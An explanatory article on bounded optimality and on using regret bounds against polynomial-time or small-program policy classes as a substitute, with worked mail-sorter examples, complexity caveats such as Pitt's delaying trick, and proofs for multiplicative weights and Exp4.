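# Regret bounds against polynomial-time policies as a stand-in for bounded optimality

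## What are bounded optimality and regret?

Bounded optimality is a standard of rational behaviour for agents with limited computing power. An agent program is bounded-optimal if no other program on the same machine does better in the environments the agent faces. Artificial intelligence researchers developed the notion in the 1980s and 1990s. Herbert Simon had earlier proposed a related idea in economics, the study of decision-makers with limited time and limited ability to deliberate. Regret, a concept from learning theory, is the reward a learner loses over a period of time compared with a benchmark, usually the best policy in some fixed set. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed so far to its next action.

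Bounded optimality is hard to prove except for very simple machines, whereas learning theorists routinely prove regret bounds. One idea is therefore to prove a suitable regret bound instead.

### Programs, machines and environments

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) starts its definition of bounded optimality with agent functions, environments and utility functions. An agent function maps every sequence of percepts (the inputs received so far) to an action, so it is a policy in the sense above. It describes the agent's behavior but not the mechanism that produces it. An environment has a set of states, a starting state, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a rule that gives the agent's percept in each state. The designer's utility function, which the agent need not contain, assigns a number to the whole history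 of states. The value of an agent function in an environment is the utility of the history it brings about. If the designer considers several possible environments, each with a probability, the value is the average weighted by those probabilities.

A machine $M$ can run any program in a finite set $\mathcal{L}_M$. At each time step, it runs the program on the current percept, updates the program's internal state and emits an action, which may be a null action if the program is still computing. The program and machine together therefore determine an agent function, including any delays. A chess program that finds the ideal move after its time has run out implements a different agent function from one that plays the ideal move in time. Many agent functions have no program on $M$ that implements them.

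Perfect rationality asks for the best agent function, whether or not any program implements it. Russell and Subramanian ask for the best program:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the expected value of program $l$, running on machine $M$, over the set of environments $\mathbf{E}$. Earlier proposals called for finding the best deliberation before each decision, but working that out also takes computing time. Here the designer instead chooses a whole program in advance, and the program's expected value already accounts for the time it spends thinking.

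Because $\mathcal{L}_M$ is finite, at least one program must attain the maximum. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory that plays tournament chess against grandmasters. An enormous but finite number of programs fit in its memory, so at least one has the best expected score, though Russell and Subramanian do not claim to know which.

### An example with a deadline

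One case where the answer can be found is a machine that sorts letters by reading the postcode, which is Russell and Subramanian's running example. Here the machine has three reading programs, with speeds and qualities taken from another of their illustrations. A program's quality is the probability that it picks the right bin, and a letter with no decision before the deadline scores zero.

| Program | Running time | Accuracy | Value if the deadline is at 6 s | Value if the deadline is equally likely anywhere from 0 to 10 s |
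|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 s | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| B | 5 s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 7 s | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 |

Suppose the next letter always arrives after six seconds. C is the most accurate program, but it is useless here because it never finishes in time. B is the bounded-optimal choice. Running A and then B does not help, because the pair needs seven seconds and only A's answer is ready in time. Russell and Subramanian prove that, for machines that run such procedures one after another, the single most accurate procedure that fits a known deadline is bounded-optimal. An uncertain deadline makes the problem harder. In the last column, C scores lower than B because it finishes only 30 percent of the time. Running A and then B now also scores 0.25, because A's answer is ready if the deadline comes early. With many procedures and an irregular distribution of deadlines, the designer already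 needs an optimisation algorithm to find the best sequence.

The example also shows how brittle the property is. If the machine ran 7/6 times as fast, C would finish in exactly six seconds and displace B.

### The asymptotic version

Complexity theory met this problem long ago. Nobody ranks sorting algorithms by their running time on one brand of processor; computer scientists compare how the time grows and ignore constant factors. Russell and Subramanian carry the habit over. Let $kM$ be the machine $M$ made $k$ times faster, and let $V^*(l, M, n, \mathbf{E})$ be the lowest value that program $l$ attains in any environment of complexity $n$. Program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal in the worst case if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$,

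$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \geq V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

This means that the program would do as well as any rival if its machine were $k$ times faster, where $k$ stays the same however complex the environment becomes. An average-case version replaces the lowest value with the expected value and drops $n_0$. Under that version, C qualifies in the six-second sorter with $k = 7/6$. A does not qualify for any $k$, because extra speed never raises its accuracy above 0.2. The definition applies $k$ to the machine's speed rather than to the deadline because these programs control their own running time, and telling one to run $k$ times longer would change what it does.

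The relaxation allows more general results. Russell and Subramanian build a single program that works for every deadline by running, one after another, the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. With the three procedures above, the sequence is nothing, A, A, C. On a machine four times as fast, it has A's answer after half a second and C's after 2.75 seconds, whereas A-then-B on the original machine delivers its answers after two and seven seconds. The faster machine is never behind, and from 2.75 seconds onwards it always has the more accurate answer. Such a result is less useful the larger $k$ is, and a factor of a billion would make the guarantee empty in practice.

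### From the best program to regret

So far the designer has known how accurate the three programs were. Russell and Subramanian also consider a designer who has to learn this from examples. For each running time, their learning procedure finds a rule whose accuracy is within $\epsilon$ of the best rule of that running time, and estimates the rule's accuracy to within $\epsilon_q$. With high probability, the program assembled from these rules falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$. The learning happens outside the agent and the theorem covers only the finished program, so letters sent to the wrong bin during training don't count toward this shortfall.

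Regret puts those letters on the bill. Let the interaction last $T$ rounds, where $T$ is the horizon, and let $\Pi$ be the comparison class, the set of policies against which one measures the learner. Write $r_t$ for the learner's reward in round $t$ and $r_t(\pi)$ for the reward that policy $\pi$ would have earned in that round. Then

$$R_T = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

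The first term is the benchmark and the second is what the learner expects to collect.

Suppose the sorter has only programs A and B, with no information about which reads better, and handles 10,000 letters under the six-second deadline. Always using B gets 5,000 letters right on average. A sorter that picks a program by coin toss for each letter gets 3,500 right, so its regret is 1,500 and grows by 0.15 with each further letter. A sorter that tries each program on 100 letters and then uses whichever did better has a regret of about 30 from the trial, plus a tiny amount for the chance that this picks A.

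Learning theorists ask for sublinear regret, meaning that $R_T / T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. The coin-tosser doesn't achieve this, but a learner whose regret is $\sqrt{T}$ does. Its total regret keeps growing, but its average regret per round falls from 0.01 after 10,000 rounds to 0.001 after a million.

Regret is relative to a comparison class. Against a class containing only program A, a sorter that always uses B has a regret of $-0.3T$. That is low, but it shows only that B outperforms A. Low regret against a richer class is more informative but also harder to achieve, statistically and computationally.

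### What the learner observes, and what it assumes

Learning problems differ in what the learner finds out after each choice. With full feedback, it learns the reward that every available action would have brought. With bandit feedback, it learns only the reward of the action it took. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, and the actions are often called arms.) If the post office later reports the correct bin for each letter, the sorter has full feedback, since it can score every possible choice. If the sorter is told only whether its own choice was right, it has bandit feedback, and a wrong guess among fifty bins leaves forty-nine possibilities. A learner with bandit feedback must sometimes try actions that look inferior, because it has no other way to learn about them.

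In a contextual bandit, the learner observes a context before it acts, here the image of the envelope, and a policy maps contexts to actions. The comparison class might contain every neural network of a certain size. Each action affects only the current round. In reinforcement learning, actions also change the state of the environment, and so affect the situations the learner meets later.

A second difference is how the rewards arise. In a stochastic environment, a fixed but unknown probability distribution generates them. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a standard case, the stochastic linear bandit. The learner picks a point $x$ in a ball of radius 1 and receives a reward whose mean is $\theta^\top x$, for some vector $\theta$ that it does not know. Every learner has worst-case regret of at least order $\sqrt{T}$ on this problem, however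 much computing power it has, so a $\sqrt{T}$ bound is the best possible up to constants and logarithmic factors. In an adversarial environment, an opponent sets the rewards however it likes, perhaps in response to what the learner has done. There is no fixed distribution to learn, and the usual benchmark is the single policy that would have done best in hindsight over the whole sequence.

Third, realizable learning assumes that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. Agnostic learning drops this assumption and guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the best member of the comparison class. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, call realizability implausible for an agent in the real world, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least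 as complex. A learner that relies on the assumption when it is false can become confident in a wrong hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak describe a two-player version of this problem, in which Alice and Bob play a known game and each assumes that the other's strategy lies in some class $H$. A strategy that does well against everything in $H$ may lie outside $H$, so if Bob plays such a strategy, Alice's assumption is false.

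Agnostic guarantees avoid this trouble and seem the natural choice for a general theory of agents, but they are considerably harder to get. In supervised learning, where the learner predicts labels from examples, some natural problems have fast algorithms in the realizable case. In the agnostic case, no fast algorithms for these problems are known, or none can exist under standard assumptions.

### What counts as efficient

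An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most a constant times some fixed power of the length of its input. The cutoff is based on how fast the number of steps grows with input length. At a billion steps per second, an input of length $n = 60$ takes a fraction of a millisecond with a method that uses $n^3$ steps (216,000 in this case), and more than 36 years with one that uses $2^n$ steps.

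NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Thousands of practical problems, such as many in scheduling and routing, are NP-hard. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Showing that a learning task is NP-hard is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that no efficient learner can do it.

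Kosoy and Pathak call a learner efficient if it runs in time polynomial in the problem size $n$ and the horizon $T$, and if its regret is at most a polynomial in $n$ times $T^{1-\alpha}$ for some fixed $\alpha > 0$. Requiring only sublinear regret would be too weak because of Pitt's delaying trick. A learner that needs $2^n$ steps of computation could act arbitrarily for the first $2^n$ rounds and only then start computing. By then $T$ is at least $2^n$, so the learner's running time is polynomial in $T$, and for fixed $n$ its regret is sublinear in the long run, even though it was useless for the first $2^n$ rounds. The stricter definition rules this learner out, because at $T = 2^n$ it may have lost about $2^n$ in reward, which for large $n$ exceeds any polynomial in $n$ times $2^{n(1-\alpha)}$.

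### The learning-theoretic agenda

Regret bounds are especially important in the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act on the goals people intend) that Vanessa Kosoy began in 2018 and updated in April 2023. MATS's *Agent Foundations*, a course description from a training programme for alignment researchers, describes the agenda as an attempt at a mathematical theory of computationally bounded, approximately rational agents. According to Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, the theory would eventually be used to prove, under explicit assumptions, that a method of aligning an AI works. Such a theory needs a definition of intelligence, and Kosoy starts from an informal one: the ability to make choices that promote one's goals in an environment one does not fully know. Regret measures how much worse an agent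 does because of that ignorance, since Kosoy compares it with an agent that knows the environment from the start. A regret bound that held in every environment of some very broad class would capture competence without reference to any particular algorithm. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable model of an ideal agent, does best on average over all computable environments but comes with no guarantee about how it will do in the one it is actually in. Kosoy wants such a guarantee for an algorithm that a real computer can run. No learner can have low regret in all computable environments, because in some of them a single early mistake is irreparable. The definition therefore needs a narrower class, and finding a suitable one is part of the agenda's unfinished work.

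### The proposed substitution

The benchmark in that definition is an agent that knows the environment. For bounded optimality, a natural choice is a weaker benchmark. Let the comparison class $\Pi$ contain every policy that some program can compute within a fixed limit, such as a number of computing steps per action that grows no faster than a given power of the problem size. Instead of proving that a program is the best one for its machine, we can then try to prove that it has low regret against all of $\Pi$. If the regret bound grows more slowly than $T$, the learner's average reward per round falls short of what the best policy in $\Pi$ would have earned by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

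This has the same form as Russell and Subramanian's guarantee for learned programs, but it also counts the losses during training. It does not require anyone to identify the best program. Like their asymptotic version, it is insensitive to constant factors in hardware speed, because a polynomial budget remains polynomial on a machine four times as fast. A regret bound is not an exact substitute for bounded optimality, because the learner may need more computing time than the policies it competes with, and because its own earlier actions may have affected the rounds on which it is compared with them.

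## How closely does a regret bound approximate bounded optimality?

The comparison is easiest for a class of policies with the limits of a real machine. Let $\Pi_{\ell,t}$ contain every policy that some program of at most $\ell$ bits computes in at most $t$ steps per decision. Here $\ell$ represents the machine's memory, and $t$ represents its speed and the deadline together. For the chess computer with eight megabytes, $\ell$ is $2^{26}$, about 67 million bits. There are fewer than $2^{\ell+1}$ programs of at most $\ell$ bits, so the class is finite and has a best policy in any environment.

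A regret bound against such a class gives approximate bounded optimality if three conditions hold. The learner $l$ must itself run on the machine $M$. The class must contain the policy of every program that $M$ can run. And the learner's regret must be at most $R$ in every environment the designer considers. In each environment the bounded-optimal program $l_{\text{opt}}$ collects no more reward than the best policy in the class, so it leads the learner by at most $R$. Averaging over environments with the designer's probabilities $p(E)$, and taking total reward as the utility, gives

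$$V(l_{\text{opt}}, M, \mathbf{E}) - V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E} p(E)\,\big[V(l_{\text{opt}}, M, E) - V(l, M, E)\big] \leq R$$

Where actions have lasting effects, regret has to compare the learner's reward with the reward a policy would have obtained if used from the start. These conditions are hard to meet together, and published regret bounds usually meet only some of them.

### Low regret without bounded optimality

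Suppose the letter sorter learns as it works, running programs A and B on each letter and using the answer from whichever has the better record so far. With full feedback, it can keep both records up to date. Its expected regret against A and B is less than ten letters, however many letters arrive, because B soon has the better record and keeps it.

On the actual machine, every answer from this sorter scores zero, because running both programs takes seven seconds and the deadline is six. Even the coin-tosser does better. The regret analysis does not capture this because, in the standard protocol of learning theory, the environment waits for the learner to answer. The learner's computing time does not reduce its reward unless the designer includes a penalty for delay.

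Low regret can also mislead when the class is too small. If the class contains only policies that decide within two seconds, A is its only reading program, and a sorter that always uses A has zero regret. But B also meets the six-second deadline and is right two and a half times as often.

A richer class closes that second gap, but the learner then usually needs more computation per letter. If the designer enlarges the class to include every program the machine can run, the machine will probably be unable to run the learner in time.

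### Bounded optimality without low regret

The converse fails because bounded optimality depends on performance averaged over the environments the designer expects. The mail-sorting machine that Russell and Subramanian analyse resets its internal state after every action, so it can't learn from one letter to the next. Suppose the designer expects to install it in an office with mostly printed addresses (probability 0.9) or one with mostly handwritten addresses (probability 0.1). One program reads 80 percent of the letters correctly in the first office and 20 percent in the second. Another does the reverse, and the deadline leaves time to run only one of them on each letter. The first program has an expected accuracy of 0.74 and the second 0.26, so the first is bounded-optimal. But if the machine is installed in the handwriting office, its regret against the two programs is 0.6 per letter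 for as long as it runs.

A machine with memory could do better, and there is then a limit on its bounded-optimal program's regret in each environment. Assume the machine can run some learner whose regret is at most $R$ in every environment, and that no program can beat the benchmark in any environment, so regret is never negative. The bounded-optimal program does at least as well as this learner on average, so its average regret is also at most $R$, and its regret in any single environment $E$ is at most $R/p(E)$. Suppose the horizon is a million rounds and $R = 1{,}000$. In an environment of probability 0.1, the program's regret is at most 10,000, or one percent of the rounds. In an environment of probability 0.001, the bound is a million, which equals the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing.

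A bounded-optimal program can have large regret in a rare environment. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and a second arm gives 1 in a rare environment of probability $10^{-7}$ and 0 otherwise. Trying the second arm once loses about 0.5 in expectation, while the expected gain over a million rounds is only $10^{-7} \times 500{,}000 = 0.05$, so the bounded-optimal program never tries it. In the rare environment, that program has a regret of 500,000. A learner that tries the second arm in the first round and then keeps to the better arm has a regret of at most 0.5 in both environments, but it is not bounded-optimal, because its average reward across environments is slightly lower. This example doesn't depend on limited computing power, since the program that never tries the second arm would be optimal on any machine.

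Bounded optimality is the right standard for a designer who trusts the probabilities assigned to the possible environments. A regret bound that holds in every environment of a class needs no probabilities, so it suits a designer who doesn't trust them, but meeting it requires some exploration that is usually wasted.

### Polynomial time is not a machine

Most theorems use the class of polynomial-time policies rather than $\Pi_{\ell,t}$ with particular values of $\ell$ and $t$, which leaves the constants and the exponent free. At a billion steps per second and with inputs of length $n = 1{,}000$, a policy that takes $n^3$ steps answers in one second. A policy that takes $n^4$ steps needs almost 17 minutes, and one that takes $10^{12} \cdot n$ steps needs more than 11 days. All three run in polynomial time, but only the first is fast enough to sort letters.

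Because the exponent is not fixed, there may be no best polynomial-time policy. A finite class of policies always has a best member, but this class is infinite, and for every policy in it there may be a better one. This can happen only on tasks where more computing time keeps increasing the reward.

The time hierarchy theorem from complexity theory does not supply them by itself, because it only concerns programs that are right on every input. It states that for every exponent $j$ there is a yes-or-no problem that some program solves in roughly $n^{j+1}$ steps and no program solves in $n^j$ steps. This does not rule out a fast program that errs on just one input of each length. For $n = 100$ there are about $10^{30}$ inputs, and an agent that meets them at random would almost certainly never see the bad one, so its expected reward would be indistinguishable from that of a perfect program.

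*Average-Case Complexity* studies this difference between the worst case and the average by pairing each problem with a probability distribution over its inputs. Some of these problems have an algorithm that, after $i$ attempts, has taken on the order of $i \cdot p(2^i n)$ steps, for some polynomial $p$, and left at most a $1/2^i$ share of the inputs unanswered. If $p$ is quadratic, each halving of the unanswered share takes roughly four times as much computation. An agent may lose very little reward on such a problem even if no polynomial-time program can answer all its inputs.

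The example therefore requires an average-case hierarchy theorem: for every $j$ there is a function $f_j$ that some program computes in polynomial time, while every program limited to $n^j$ steps is right on only about half of the inputs. To construct $f_j$, we split each $n$-bit input into a front part and a back part of $2\log_2 n$ bits, so that each front part goes with $n^2$ different back parts. For each of those $n^2$ inputs in order, we run the first $n$ programs from a fixed list of all programs for $n^j$ steps, take a weighted vote of their answers, and set $f_j$ to the answer that loses. Every program starts with weight 1, and we multiply its weight by $1+\eta$ when it is right and by $1-\eta$ when it is wrong.

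Because the correct answer always goes against the weighted majority, the total weight never rises above its starting value of $n$. A program that was right $r$ times and wrong $w$ times has weight $(1+\eta)^r(1-\eta)^w$, so this number is at most $n$. Taking logarithms and setting $\eta = \sqrt{\ln n}/n$ gives $r - w \leq 2n\sqrt{\ln n}$, and hence

$$\frac{r}{n^2} \leq \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sqrt{\ln n}}{n}$$

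The same limit holds for every front part, so it holds for all $n$-bit inputs together. At $n = 1{,}000$ the limit is 50.3 percent. Every program is among the first $n$ once $n$ is large enough, so the limit eventually applies to all of them. Computing $f_j$ takes about $n^2 \cdot n \cdot n^j = n^{j+3}$ steps, which is polynomial.

Suppose an agent faces a contextual bandit in which each context consists of a number $j$, drawn with probability $2^{-j}$, and a random $n$-bit input $x$. The agent earns 1 if it answers $f_j(x)$ and 0 otherwise. The programs on the list see the same context, including $j$. A policy that looks only at the current context and takes at most $n^c$ steps is right about half the time when $j \geq c$, which happens with probability $2^{1-c}$, so its expected reward is at most about $1 - 2^{-c}$. A policy that computes $f_1$ to $f_c$ exactly and guesses on the rest also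 runs in polynomial time, and it earns $1 - 2^{-(c+1)}$. With $c = 5$, the two figures are 0.969 and 0.984. For every polynomial-time policy, another with a larger exponent earns more. The rewards approach 1, but no polynomial-time policy reaches it.

The environment in this example is unusual because no single polynomial bounds the time needed to compute its rewards. If a program could compute the reward of each of the two answers from the context in polynomial time, an agent could do the same and pick the better answer, which would be optimal. Still, a theorist who writes "regret against the best polynomial-time policy" has to rule out such cases or reword the claim. For example, the theorist could fix the exponent in advance, or prove sublinear regret against each polynomial-time policy separately, with a bound that gets worse as the policy's exponent grows.

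### Pitt's delaying trick

The same looseness applies to the learner. Suppose the rounds are independent draws from one distribution, and a learner that has processed $m$ observations loses $1/\sqrt{m}$ more per round, in expectation, than the best policy. Processing $m$ observations takes $2^m$ steps, because the learner searches through exponentially many possibilities. It cannot process a million observations, but it can process the first $\log_2 T$ and ignore the rest. This takes $2^{\log_2 T} = T$ steps, so the learner runs in polynomial time. Its total regret is about $T/\sqrt{\log_2 T}$, which is sublinear because $1/\sqrt{\log_2 T}$ goes to zero as $T$ grows.

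| Horizon $T$ | Observations the learner uses | Its average regret | Average regret if it could use all its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 20 | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| $10^{12}$ | 40 | 0.16 | 0.000002 |
| $10^{30}$ | 100 | 0.10 | below $10^{-14}$ |

Reducing the average regret to 0.01 would take 10,000 usable observations and therefore a horizon of $2^{10{,}000}$ rounds, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

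The delaying trick goes back to Pitt (1989), in *Inductive Inference, DFAs, and Computational Complexity*. Pitt considered a learner that receives an endless stream of examples from an unknown language and must eventually settle on a correct description of it. Requiring each update to take time polynomial in the data seen so far doesn't enforce efficiency, because any learner that eventually succeeds can meet the requirement by delaying its conclusions until it has seen more data.

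Attempts to forbid the trick by restricting the learner's behavior have had mixed success. Yoshinaka proposed three rules: the current hypothesis must fit all the data so far, the learner must keep it until the data contradict it, and the learner may propose only languages it can learn. Case and Kötzing (2009), in *Difficulties in Forcing Fairness of Polynomial Time Inductive Inference*, refuted the claim that these rules together stop the trick. In one of the settings they studied, the rules allow delays of any degree; in the other two, they block some delaying tricks but not all. The survey *Efficiency in the Identification in the Limit Learning Paradigm* describes how best to build efficiency into the definition as an open problem.

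### The definition of an efficient low-regret learner

For regret, a simpler remedy is to restrict the rate. The definition Kosoy and Pathak use limits regret to a polynomial in the problem size $n$ times $T^{1-\alpha}$, as *Online Sparse Linear Regression* (Foster, Kale and Karloff, 2016) had already done. The delayed learner exceeds this limit for every $\alpha > 0$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $T = 10^{12}$, for instance, $T^{1-\alpha}$ is about 63 billion, while the learner loses about 160 billion, and the ratio keeps growing with $T$.

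A still cruder learner shows why the rate matters. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning*, consider the prediction of yes-or-no labels for strings of $d$ bits. Guessing at random has a regret of $T/2$ if some rule in the class makes no mistakes. At $T = 2^d$ the number $d$ equals $\log_2 T$, so

$$\frac{T}{2} = d \cdot \frac{T}{2\log_2 T}$$

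The stricter definition requires regret to be at most a polynomial in $d$ times a sublinear function of $T$. A definition that accepted any sublinear function of $T$ would also accept random guessing, which learns nothing. The stricter definition rejects random guessing because no polynomial in $d$ bounds $2^{\alpha d}/2$.

The stricter definition guarantees a useful result after polynomially many rounds. If the regret is at most $P(n)\,T^{1-\alpha}$, the average regret drops below $\epsilon$ once $T$ reaches $(P(n)/\epsilon)^{1/\alpha}$. Foster and colleagues use this to prove that one learning problem is hard. In each round, the learner may look at only a few of an example's $d$ features before predicting a number, and the benchmark is the best linear rule that uses $s$ features. They convert an NP-hard covering problem into a stream of such examples. If a small cover exists, some rule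 predicts perfectly, so a learner with low regret must have a small total loss. If none exists, every learner loses at least a constant amount per round in expectation. One could therefore decide the covering problem by running an efficient low-regret learner for polynomially many rounds and adding up its losses. If the learner's regret were merely sublinear, its losses might not distinguish the two cases until $T$ was exponential in $d$.

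The exponents are unrestricted here too. With $P(n) = n$, $n = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a learner with $\alpha = 1/2$ needs $10^8$ rounds and one with $\alpha = 0.1$ needs $10^{40}$, yet both count as efficient. The definition also depends on what counts as the problem size. Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound grows with the range of the rewards, so they require the input to give a limit on that range in unary, with as many marks as the number itself. In decimal, a range of a thousand would take only four digits, and regret proportional to the range would be exponential in the number of digits.

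### Extra time for the learner

In asymptotic bounded optimality, the agent gets a machine $k$ times as fast as its rivals', where $k$ is a constant. In an efficient low-regret guarantee, the learner's advantage has no constant limit. Suppose the comparators take $n^2$ steps per decision and the learner takes $n^3 T$, which the definition permits. The learner then needs a machine $nT$ times as fast to meet the same deadline. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $T = 10^6$, that factor is a billion, and doubling the number of rounds doubles it. Kalavasis and colleagues remark that a limit polynomial in $\log T$ would be more natural than one polynomial in $T$. They keep the looser limit because it strengthens their impossibility result, which then also rules out learners with less time.

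A regret bound closer to Russell and Subramanian's definition would compare a learner allowed $k \cdot t$ steps per decision with the class $\Pi_{\ell,t}$, where $k$ does not depend on the problem size or the horizon. A learner that runs every program in the class formally satisfies this, but its $k$ is at least the number of programs.

Extra time does not always help either. In the regression problem of Foster and colleagues, the benchmark rule makes each prediction with $s$ multiplications, while the learner may use any polynomial amount of time. The learner may also see more features than the benchmark, up to $D \ln(d)\, s$ for any constant $D$. Extra features help a learner with unlimited time, because the regret bound of their inefficient algorithm contains the factor $d^2/(s'-s)^2$, where $s'$ is the number of features it sees. With $d = 100$, this factor falls from 2,500 with two extra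 features to 25 with twenty. But even with both advantages, no polynomial-time learner achieves regret of order $T^{1-\alpha}$ for any $\alpha > 0$ unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

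## Can a learner with unlimited time compete with every small program?

A learner with unlimited computing time can run every program of up to $\ell$ bits in every round and record how well each one does. For prediction and contextual bandits, this is enough for low regret. The number of programs grows exponentially with $\ell$, but the amount of data the learner needs grows only in proportion to $\ell$.

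This is because a bad policy rarely looks good for long. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares learning with choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. The more poor archers there are, the more likely it is that one of them hits the bullseye by luck. More trial shots solve the problem. A policy that guesses between two actions has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row, so twenty rounds remove nearly all of a million guessers. Squaring the number of guessers only doubles the number of rounds needed.

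### Multiplicative weights

It is convenient here to count losses instead of rewards, where a loss is 1 minus the reward and lies between 0 and 1. The multiplicative-weights algorithm starts from $N$ policies and a small positive number $\eta$, the learning rate. With full feedback, it works as follows:

1. Give every policy a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick a policy at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and take the action it chooses.
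3. Work out the loss $y$ that each policy would have had in this round, and multiply its weight by $e^{-\eta y}$.

The construction of $f_j$ in the previous section used almost the same update, there to defeat the programs on a list.

The regret bound follows from watching the total weight. Let $W_t$ be the total at the start of round $t$, so that $W_1 = N$, and let $q_t(j)$ be policy $j$'s share of it. Let $Y^*$ be the total loss of the best policy. After $T$ rounds the total weight is at least the weight of that one policy, which is $e^{-\eta Y^*}$. On the other hand, each round shrinks the total by an amount that depends on the learner's expected loss. Because $e^{-x} \leq 1 - x + x^2/2$ for $x \geq 0$, and $1 + z \leq e^z$,

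$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} = \sum_j q_t(j)\, e^{-\eta y_t(j)} \leq \exp\left(-\eta \sum_j q_t(j)\, y_t(j) + \frac{\eta^2}{2} \sum_j q_t(j)\, y_t(j)^2\right)$$

Multiplying these ratios over all rounds, comparing the result with $e^{-\eta Y^*}$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\sum_{t}\sum_j q_t(j)\, y_t(j) - Y^* \leq \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2} \sum_{t}\sum_j q_t(j)\, y_t(j)^2$$

The left side is the regret. Losses are at most 1, so the last term is at most $\eta T/2$, and setting $\eta = \sqrt{2 \ln N / T}$ gives regret of at most $\sqrt{2T \ln N}$. The argument assumes nothing about where the losses come from, so it also holds when an adversary chooses them.

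### Exp4

With bandit feedback the learner cannot carry out the third step, because it doesn't know what the policies that preferred other actions would have lost. Auer and colleagues solved this in 2002 with an algorithm called Exp4. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the name stands for exploration, exploitation, exponentiation and experts ("expert" being the usual word for a policy in this literature). One round of Exp4 with $K$ actions goes like this:

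1. Observe the context, and let every policy choose an action.
2. For each action $a$, add up the shares of weight of the policies that chose it. Call the sum $p_t(a)$.
3. Draw an action $A$ with these probabilities, take it, and observe its loss $c$.
4. Estimate the loss of $A$ as $c/p_t(A)$ and the loss of every other action as 0.
5. Multiply the weight of each policy that chose $A$ by $e^{-\eta c/p_t(A)}$, and leave the other weights alone.

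Dividing by $p_t(A)$ makes the estimates right on average. Suppose policies with 60 percent of the weight send a letter to bin 1, and bin 1 is wrong, so its loss is 1. With probability 0.6 the learner tries bin 1 and estimates its loss as $1/0.6$. With probability 0.4 it tries another bin and estimates the loss of bin 1 as 0. The average estimate is $0.6 \times (1/0.6) + 0.4 \times 0 = 1$, the true loss.

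The inequality from the full-feedback proof holds for estimated losses too, even when they exceed 1. Only the squared term changes. The policies that chose $A$ have a combined share of $p_t(A)$ and an estimated loss of $c/p_t(A)$ each, so the squared term for the round is

$$p_t(A) \cdot \frac{c^2}{p_t(A)^2} = \frac{c^2}{p_t(A)} \leq \frac{1}{p_t(A)}$$

The learner takes action $a$ with probability $p_t(a)$, and so the expected value of $1/p_t(A)$ is at most $K$. The regret is therefore at most $\ln N/\eta + \eta K T/2$, and setting $\eta = \sqrt{2 \ln N/(KT)}$ gives

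$$R_T \leq \sqrt{2KT \ln N}$$

This argument comes from Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*. The regret bound is larger than with full feedback by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$. It can't be improved much, because *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (2024) gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt{KT \ln(N/K)}$ for $N > K$. The lower bound applies to every learner that faces the worst possible set of policies, however much computing power the learner has.

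The class of policies can also be infinite. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a learner for this case when there are two actions, and the contexts and losses are independent draws from one distribution. The class must have a finite VC dimension $d$, the largest number of contexts on which it can produce every possible pattern of choices. The learner acts at random for the first rounds. It then keeps one policy for each pattern of choices that the class produces on the contexts seen so far, and runs a variant of Exp4 on these policies. There are at most $(eT/d)^d$ patterns, so the logarithm of their number is at most about $d \ln(T/d)$, and the regret is of order $\sqrt{T d \ln(T/d)}$.

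### The price of tracking every program

Let the policies be all programs of $\ell$ bits, where we pad shorter programs to that length and stop each program after a fixed number of steps. Then $N = 2^\ell$ and the bound becomes $\sqrt{2KT\ell \ln 2}$. For two actions, a million rounds and $\ell = 1{,}000$ (125 bytes), the bound is about 52,700, or 0.053 per round. To push the average regret below 0.05, the learner needs 1.1 million rounds. Against all programs that fit in the eight megabytes of Russell and Subramanian's chess computer, still with two actions, it would need about 74 billion. The number of rounds needed grows only linearly with program length.

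With $\ell = 1{,}000$, the learner stores and updates $2^{1000}$ weights, roughly $10^{301}$. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* gives the running time of Exp4 as order $N + K$ per round, which excludes the time needed to run the policies.

We can also calculate how many programs a given computer can track. Suppose it performs $10^{12}$ operations per decision and each policy needs $10^6$. It can then follow about $10^6$ policies, or about $2^{20}$, so the learner competes with all programs of 20 bits. Doubling the computer's speed adds one bit to that length. There is enough data at this scale, since the regret bound against a million policies over a million rounds is about 7,400, less than one percent of the rounds.

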